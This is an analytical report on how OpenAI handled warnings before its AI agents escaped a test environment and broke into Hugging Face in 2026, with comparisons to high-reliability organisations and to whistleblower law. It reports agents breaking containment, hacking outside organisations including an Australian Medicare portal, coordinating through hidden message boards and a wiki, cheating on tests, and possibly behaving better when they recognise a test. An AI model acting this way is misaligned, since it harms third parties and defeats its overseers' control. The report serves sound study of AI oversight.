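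OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite its testers' vague impression that something was wrong, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests revealed a specific failure. The company may have learned from the earlier mistake, become more cautious after the summer's incidents, or simply found a measured failure harder to dismiss. Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which OpenAI delayed a model because of doubts that nobody could yet measure.

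### Which decisions become public

Outsiders usually learn that a company overruled its doubters only if the release goes badly or someone leaves and talks about it. Suppose a company releases 20 models despite internal doubts, two of them cause visible trouble, and the company announces all five of its decisions to stop a release. The public would see five stops and two overrides, although overrides were four times as common as stops.

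Even less is known publicly about the board's record. Fortune (2025) described Kolter's committee as a four-person panel with the authority to halt a release, but Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted one. If it has not, OpenAI's leaders may have fixed every serious problem first, or the committee may have approved releases it should have delayed.

The published frameworks establish who has the power to decide, and SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to misdescribe its process. Company accounts like the one about GPT-4o can show what kind of evidence the company discounted, though the company chooses what to include. Neither the frameworks nor these accounts can show how often reviewers object, how often they are right, or whether their objections reach the board intact.

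OpenAI may already have much of the information needed to find out how often it has overruled a reviewer who was right. Under its framework, the company documents the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. If it also recorded each reviewer's doubts before the decision, it could check them against what happened later and count those cases.

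## Missed warnings before the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's staff received more definite warnings than the vague impressions its testers had of GPT-4o. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had first seen agents getting around their restrictions more than six weeks earlier.

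After each warning, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to keep running tests and training inside the company. No release depended directly on these decisions. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### The warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. It contains the fullest public account of what employees noticed and how they responded:

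| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no halt |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of a server the tests relied on | They took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about |
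| 7 July | No new warning reported | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the same hacking test | They stopped the test and linked the agents to the break-in |

The message board was a set of notes that agents left for each other on a shared server. Agents had begun leaving them on 12 May, when one asked for a file it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended agents working on separate tasks to communicate.

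The repairs of 5 and 6 July held only briefly. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and later that day they set up a new message board. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

### What the leaders did not know

OpenAI says that during the July repairs, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But on-call responders had identified the board eight days before the repairs began, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone hid this information. If its account is right, this is a clear case of structural secrecy.

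Some of the missing information had never reached anyone, which makes it a case of ignorance. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the model's recorded reasoning and found that cheating and attempts to exploit the training environment had increased during training. It also found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Anyone comparing the board with the test results at the time could have seen that impossible tasks were causing much of the activity.

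On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the run could continue, even though the responders had already traced the alert to agents that were using the board and moving around the network. Structural secrecy therefore does not explain the advice, and OpenAI gives no reason for it. The staff may have thought the agents could not get any further, or they may have lacked the authority to stop a research team's test.

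Structural secrecy alone also does not easily explain the restart on 7 July. The repairs limited what agents could ask the server to do, so someone had presumably linked the agents to the compromise. OpenAI says it fixed the known weaknesses, but it does not say that anyone had to show that the environment would now contain the agents. If nobody had to, the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted the tests to stay off.

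The way staff classified the problem may have mattered as much as who knew about it. Security teams usually respond to a compromised server by finding the vulnerability, fixing it and telling the software's maker. OpenAI's responders did all three within two days. But the agents that built the second board had been trained while the first one was in use, and fixing the vulnerability did not change what they had learned. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. NASA's booster project had made a similar mistake by not counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

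### Evidence for the other explanations

To show normalisation of deviance, an investigator would need evidence that OpenAI's staff first treated the agents' escapes as violations and later accepted them because no harm had followed. The order of events is suggestive, since each warning was more serious than the last and the tests went on. However, different people may have handled each warning, and if the on-call staff in June had never heard about the May escape, they could not have grown used to it.

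They might instead have grown used to agents cheating in general. OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem that affects all of today's leading language models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. People who deal with cheating every week could easily dismiss one more agent looking for answers in the wrong place as a nuisance. This is plausible, but Diane Vaughan supported her account of Challenger with years of documents in which engineers reclassified the damage. Equivalent evidence here would be incident tickets in which staff compared a new escape with earlier ones they had tolerated, and not with the original rule against internet access.

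California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pointed to something closer to motivated reasoning at OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

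No court has tested these allegations. Even if OpenAI was in a great hurry, that would establish a motive but would not show that it affected anyone's judgement of the alert. Better evidence would be a message in which someone looked for reasons to dismiss the alert because a halt would be inconvenient. It would also help to know whether the same responders were stricter about similar alerts when no research depended on their decision.

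There is even less evidence for groupthink, because OpenAI does not describe a meeting where anyone could have suppressed a doubt. The advice of 27 June may have come from one or two people on a shift. An assessment by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, cannot supply the missing details because it covered only about a week around the break-in.

A separate incident is some evidence of silence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant programming wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The independent researchers who discovered the edits took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

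Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. According to Nolan, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that does not address the claim about executives. If the employees were right, they kept quiet because of pressure from above, which is different from groupthink. Their silence also concerned what to tell the public, so it does not explain why colleagues let the hacking test continue in June.

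### How much is hindsight?

Commentators described the missed warnings in stronger terms than OpenAI did. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's wording, because an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

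In July, OpenAI staff closed the routes they knew about, and the agents found another within about a day of the restart. The same response in May might only have delayed the break-in. Keeping the tests off until someone had rebuilt the environment would have been much more likely to work. Responding early would also have helped because the model would have spent less of its training with a message board available.

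Hindsight also makes the alert of 27 June look more unusual than it may have seemed to the people on call, who probably dealt with many that came to nothing. But even if almost every alert is harmless, that does not by itself justify letting the tests run. The reasoning is the same as for delaying a launch. If a break-in at another company would do 500 times as much harm as a pause, and a pause would prevent it, pausing after every alert is worthwhile as long as more than one alert in 500 is a real emergency.

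The restart on 7 July is the easiest decision to criticise without hindsight. By then, responders had found an administrator-level compromise, and OpenAI was about to give hacking-trained models another chance to attack the same kind of environment. The May sighting is harder to judge. The internet access broke a rule, but OpenAI has not published what the team wrote about it or whom they told.

Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The people who expanded that monitoring already knew what to look for, so OpenAI's claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch something new. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who received the 27 June alert let the run continue.

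Something similar may have happened on 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state alleges OpenAI detected the agent within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If the allegation is true, detection had improved considerably since July, but the company was still slow to stop a run after a warning.

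### The Medicare portal

In June, an experimental OpenAI model got into a non-public website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was trying to find out how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records. The break-in became public in September.

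OpenAI says it did not find out about its agent's intrusion until August, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. If nobody at the company knew, the problem for roughly the first two months was detection, and nobody could have discounted a warning or failed to pass it on.

The rest of the delay came after people knew about the break-in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that employees had treated it as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which draws on the BBC's reporting, adds that the notification went to a general email inbox. Kwon accepted that the company should have contacted ministers directly. In an apology on 28 September, OpenAI had already admitted that it should have shared its first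 findings sooner.

Kwon's explanation resembles what happened on 5 July. In both cases, people with technical expertise treated an agent's behaviour as a technical fault, and those with wider responsibility did not learn what it meant. But Kwon was a senior executive defending his company. OpenAI may instead have wanted to tell as few people as possible about another break-in because, by August, it was already under heavy criticism over Hugging Face. Internal messages from August might show which explanation is right.

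The government may have been slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident. He said it had taken no more than 48 hours to tell the government of New South Wales about another break-in. This change is useful because waiting for a complete explanation can delay warnings that people could use to protect themselves.

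### One company or several?

OpenAI replied that California had singled it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Anthropic's experience partly supports him. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had misconfigured, some of which took place as early as April. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had wrongly believed that its tests were contained, and the problem lasted for months.

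However, a misconfigured test suggests ignorance more than a discounted warning. Staff who wrongly believe that a test is sealed have no reason to stop it. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had received a warning from their own monitoring tool. Putting Anthropic in the same category would require evidence that someone there noticed the models' outside activity between April and July and let the tests continue.

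Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so a competitor's accident may have prompted it to look. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told the Australian committee that after the Hugging Face incident the company had searched hundreds of millions of interaction records for similar break-ins at Australian government sites. It found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company searching its own records can find only events that were recorded and that its staff think to look for.

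OpenAI's numbers look worse, but they are hard to compare with other developers'. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, while telling investigators that there had been more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and a company that runs more tests or looks harder for escapes will find more. A fair comparison would require each developer to use the same definition of an incident and report how many tests it had run.

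Agents have therefore escaped from tests at more than one company. The evidence that staff saw warnings and carried on comes only from OpenAI, but this may partly reflect how much OpenAI has published.

### Inquiries since October

The Australian committee sent its early advice to the prime minister on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* adds that it also called for clear reporting deadlines and planned to finish its final report at the end of November. The government separately accepted all the recommendations of its own rapid review, including mandatory reporting and a new regulator that could impose penalties. These proposals cover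 what companies should disclose and who should check them, but do not explain why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

California's lawsuit may eventually resolve that question, but the two sides still disagree about how OpenAI discovered the break-in. The California Attorney General says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and its responders contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding stolen credentials. Hugging Face then supplied the details that connected the two investigations.

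Internal messages from 26 May to 7 July would be the most useful evidence. They could show whether the on-call staff in June knew about the escape in May, why they advised against stopping, and who approved the restart. California says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

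## The argument for treating AI developers like high-reliability organisations

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff saw several warnings but kept the tests running. Some critics want AI developers to work like high-reliability organisations, which run a hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about why these organisations are safe and whether others can imitate them.

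### What the Berkeley researchers found

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations with good safety records, whereas most research on disasters starts with an accident. They chose two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the electricity company that ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization* (1990), Roberts suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

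On an aircraft carrier, a young crew launches and lands jets in quick succession on a short deck, close to fuel and bombs. La Porte and Paula Consolini's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991) describes how such organisations changed how they made decisions as the work got harder. In quiet periods, people followed rank and written procedures. When the pace increased, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, so a senior officer might defer to a junior specialist. In an emergency, everyone switched to rehearsed roles.

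Anyone on deck could halt flight operations, and officers rewarded people who admitted mistakes. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman reported losing a tool that a jet engine could have sucked in. The officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, drew five principles from this research in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

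- Preoccupation with failure: people treat a small error as a sign that something larger may be wrong.
- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust a convenient explanation for an odd result.
- Sensitivity to operations: managers keep track of what is actually happening on the front line.
- Commitment to resilience: people practise containing errors, because some will get through.
- Deference to expertise: the person who knows most about a problem decides, whatever their rank.

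A crew that worked this way would probably have stopped OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the agents' message board.

### Normal accidents and near misses

The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and a failure spreads too quickly for anyone to interrupt it. Operators need freedom to work out an unfamiliar problem, but a fast-spreading failure requires everyone to follow a central plan at once. Perrow thought that nuclear plants needed both and that no organisation could provide both. The carrier crews partly answer his argument, because they switched between the two ways of working.

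The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. It had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sent pilots running to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

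The alarm, an extra safeguard, created a new danger. Sagan also found that officers often had reasons to play down such episodes, which limited what the armed forces learned from them. La Porte did not claim that high-reliability practices guarantee safety, and he titled a 1996 paper *High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk*.

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, and three colleagues raised further objections in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). One was that the Berkeley researchers had chosen organisations for their success, so they could not show that the habits they saw had caused it. If 100 organisations had identical habits and each had a 2% chance of disaster every year, about 55 would have avoided disaster after 30 years by luck (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55), and a visitor to those 55 might well credit their habits. Luck is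 unlikely to explain the carriers' success, because they had tens of thousands of chances to fail, but better equipment might explain some of it.

Leveson and her colleagues also pointed out that the technology in these studies was fairly stable and that the people using it understood it well. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that one error rarely spreads.

Finally, they distinguished reliability from safety. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The sensors and the software had both done what their designers specified, so making them more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft.

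### Robinson's case

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He explained his resignation in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wants the leading AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

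Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He said in a radio interview that this had worked well for chatbots but that agents acting in the world need far more rigour (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He pointed out that airports have fail-safes, so a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

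OpenAI's fail-safe did not work in the September training incident. The company reported that its monitor alerted staff but failed to switch the model off automatically. OpenAI then depended on people reacting quickly.

La Porte and Consolini had similarly argued that organisations like the ones they studied cannot learn about their worst failures by trial and error, because a single error may be catastrophic. Robinson thinks the same is true of losing control of an AI system. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he believes this would do far more harm than a single meltdown and might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

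Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely, running reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. OpenAI may employ such people in teams he did not deal with, although the company statements that reporters quoted did not address this. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he is not a programmer or data scientist, and that his team's job was to explain the models to outsiders. He is therefore a better witness to how OpenAI prepared its launches than to how well its engineers built their test environments.

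### The replies

OpenAI responded that it makes sure its models do not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The pauses mostly came after agents had escaped. Robinson objects that OpenAI expects to solve problems as they arise, and listing recent fixes does little to answer that objection.

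Joshua Achiam largely agreed with him. Achiam had led a safety team at OpenAI before becoming its "chief futurist", and Gizmodo reported his resignation before Robinson's. He wrote that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI, and that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

An OpenAI employee who writes under the name "roon" defended iterative deployment as a massive success. Roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this by releasing models. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI, regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing models with known flaws, which speeds up releases without helping companies learn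 faster.

Brundage has the better argument, because a company can fix the faults it knows about before releasing a model in stages. The Hugging Face break-in came from a test of a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so that lesson did not come from iterative deployment. For the same reason, slower releases alone would not have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI would have had to apply the same caution to its internal tests.

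Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks Robinson's remedy is necessary but will not be enough for systems much more capable than people. Engineers know what a safe state is for a reactor and how to reach it, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI model will choose safely when no one is watching. Robinson agrees that this science is missing. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that "we don't know how" to align AI, and his essay calls for new science before companies build significantly more capable models. The two disagree more about timing. Robinson thinks the need for outside safety expertise is new, while Mowshowitz thinks the companies should have prepared earlier.

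### Four premises

The argument for copying high-reliability organisations depends on four claims:

1. AI developers suffer the same failures of review as NASA, Boeing and the others.
2. The remedies caused the safety that other industries achieved.
3. The conditions that made the remedies work exist at AI developers, or someone can create them.
4. Developers can bear the cost while competing with each other.

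Someone could accept any three of these claims and still reasonably reject the conclusion. Robinson's evidence is mostly about the failures inside AI companies, and the other claims need support from elsewhere.

### Do AI developers fail in the same ways?

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest case for treating AI developers like high-reliability organisations. They find four mechanisms of failure in Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Each case shows some more clearly than others, but they argue that AI developers face all four at once. AI developers are also young companies, whereas Boeing had 50 years of experience with the 737.

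The Hugging Face incident supports the claim about structural secrecy, but the evidence on the burden of proof is more mixed. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted onto those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. That may describe OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July, but the company has also treated some models as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out.

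Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual. They accept that one would also expect safety researchers to leave and company policies to change in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They acknowledge that AI developers are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness does not prevent drift if the incentives and reporting lines stay the same, but admit that this is hard to verify.

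They chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say these cases cannot show how often the mechanisms end in failure. The Berkeley researchers studied only successes, which is the opposite problem. A better study would compare organisations that face similar hazards but work differently, including some that had accidents and some that did not.

### Did the remedies produce the safety?

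Flying from carriers became much safer over several decades, but almost everything about it changed during that time. According to the Navy's safety statistics, the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954 and 39 in 1996. Between those years, the Navy introduced standard procedures, better aircraft and angled flight decks, which let a pilot who missed the arresting cables take off again. The habits that the Berkeley researchers admired probably helped, but nobody can say how much. It is similarly unclear how much SUBSAFE, INPO and airline crew training improved safety.

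Whether a remedy works may also depend on the organisation using it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people, incentives and management, and that accidents can happen even when no single component has failed. It criticises AI developers for adopting isolated practices, such as audits and documentation, as "risk-reduction rituals" without showing how these make anyone safer.

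By this reasoning, a developer could not add a safety culture as a separate component. The seaman's report worked because his officers valued it, the rest of the crew knew what to do next, and the aircraft had somewhere else to land. An AI developer that copied only the right to stop work might lack all three conditions.

Evidence of safety in one setting can also mislead when applied to another. Kroll and colleagues say Boeing told regulators that the MCAS software's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence that it would be safe in the 737 MAX. But the two versions differed in important ways, including that the tanker's compared two sensors while the MAX's relied on one. Anyone who cites a carrier's safety record to support a rule for AI developers should check for similar differences.

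Kroll and colleagues think AI is less novel than many people assume, and that developers should learn from other industries. They want developers to create senior safety posts, reward habitual critics and examine themselves honestly after near misses. Unlike Robinson, they dismiss worries about hypothetical future AI as a distraction. Their analysis of organisations doesn't depend on that view, and it applies just as well to the AI agents that have already escaped.

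### How AI development differs

An AI model's failures are often harder to recognise than a machine's. Barkett and colleagues note that engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but may be unable to tell whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. They may be right that this makes the danger greater, but it also makes the remedy harder to use, because people can report an anomaly or stop work because of it only if they recognise it as one.

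AI developers also have little history from which to estimate how often serious failures happen. By contrast, civil nuclear reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and a single reactor may operate for 40 years or more. Robinson considers today's AI systems far more capable and dangerous than those of even six months ago, so a good record with an older model is weak evidence of its successor's safety.

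Rapid change also makes it harder to write useful procedures. A carrier crew can rehearse a landing thousands of times because each one is much like the last, but an AI developer's staff may have to contain a model with abilities that no earlier model had.

The most unusual difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, developers can normally rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.3%. If it behaves well in 900 of those tests because it recognises them as tests, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. Developers wouldn't know which 100 to count, so they couldn't make this correction.

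Redundancy, such as extra pumps in a reactor, is also less effective against capable agents than against equipment failures. An agent may try one safeguard after another until it finds a gap, as OpenAI's agents did after the repairs in July. Experience of guarding against spies and saboteurs may therefore be more useful for containing agents than experience of equipment failures. Robinson's comparison with airports works better for human mistakes, such as a wrongly configured test.

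Some differences favour AI developers. They can record almost everything an agent does, and they can run the same model again under altered conditions, which investigators cannot do with a crashed aircraft. They can also hire people from older industries. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear companies chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the first nuclear-powered submarine, to lead INPO. However, Wilkinson had already worked with naval reactors, so more of his knowledge carried over than an aviation expert's would at an AI company.

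### The cost under competition

High reliability requires spare staff, frequent rehearsals and time to stop work. The organisations in the Berkeley studies could afford these more easily than most companies can. The Navy and air traffic control had public funding, and the electricity company was a regulated monopoly that could recover many of its costs from customers.

An AI developer that took 20% longer over everything would make ten months' progress in a year (12 ÷ 1.2), leaving it two months behind an otherwise identical rival. Its leaders might accept that, but they would face constant pressure to cut the extra work.

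Airlines also compete and are still very safe, partly because they all have to meet the regulator's standards. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety worsened at American nuclear reactors after deregulation exposed their owners to market prices, and some measures of it may have improved. But those owners still answered to the NRC and INPO, and they earned nothing from a reactor while it was shut for safety problems, whereas an AI developer may profit from a risky model for as long as nothing goes wrong.

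Common rules would put careful developers at less of a disadvantage. Robinson thinks governments could make redundancy an industry-wide expectation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for developers to slow down, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed his plan. An agreement among the leading companies would help only while they kept to it and no outsider caught up.

How much evidence a practice needs also depends on its cost. Suppose accidents cause an expected loss of 20 units a year, and a practice that costs 1 unit would halve that loss if it worked at an AI developer. Even with only a 20% chance of working, it would save an expected 2 units (20 × 0.5 × 0.2), so it is worth adopting. An automatic shutdown that someone tests regularly might be this cheap. Months of extra planning before every training run might cost 10 units, and would only break even if they were certain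 to halve the loss. A developer that counts only its own losses may still reject the cheap practice, because much of the harm from an escaped agent falls on other organisations, as it did on Hugging Face.

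## Whether dissent and stop-work rules transfer to AI developers

Letting staff object to a test or stop it is a much smaller burden than months of extra planning. In other industries, such rights seemed to work best when they came with protection from punishment, a duty to answer objections, and an authority who was not responsible for the schedule. AI developers now offer some protection and answer some objections, but the people who answer are often also responsible for the schedule.

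Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October, citing The New York Times. If the account is accurate, executives answered the warning, but nobody independent of the release schedule considered it.

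### Company channels

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The company backed down after press coverage.

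In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to protect people who went public after those routes had failed. That summer, senators asked Altman about agreements that might have kept employees from reporting risks to regulators, as Whistleblower Network News reported.

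OpenAI now has a "Raising Concerns Policy" that lets any employee report a breach of the Preparedness Framework or a problem with how the company applies it, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026, staff could report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns.

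These channels suit someone who has seen a broken rule better than someone who thinks a test is too weak. At the US nuclear regulator, employees can formally challenge a judgement even if it broke no rule, and can appeal if a manager rejects the challenge. Neither company's framework gives reviewers a similar right to appeal to the board or delays a release while an appeal is pending.

### Legal protection

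California's SB 53 has given some AI employees whistleblower protection since January 2026. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill's scope.

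| Measure | Who is covered | What they can report | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
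| EU reporting tool | People with a work connection to a model's developer | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a superior |

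The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 partly solves this by covering dangers that break no law. However, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee worried about poor monitoring of a test might struggle to show that the danger was that large. An engineer who noticed an escaped agent by chance might not be covered, because safety is not part of the engineer's job.

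SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. This is better than a hotline that nobody has to answer, but the schedule is too slow for a test already in progress. OpenAI's agents, for example, began breaking into Hugging Face two weeks after the alert of 27 June.

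Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it is unclear how much that protection would help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

Federal protection is uncertain. Grassley tried to speed up his bill in late September, but it was still pending in early November. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau and colleagues (2026) write that voters seem to want action on AI but that its form is still unclear. If Congress does not pass Grassley's bill before the new members take their seats in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

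### The three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood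 Research and had helped METR with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI fired the three researchers.

OpenAI said the researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company denied firing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

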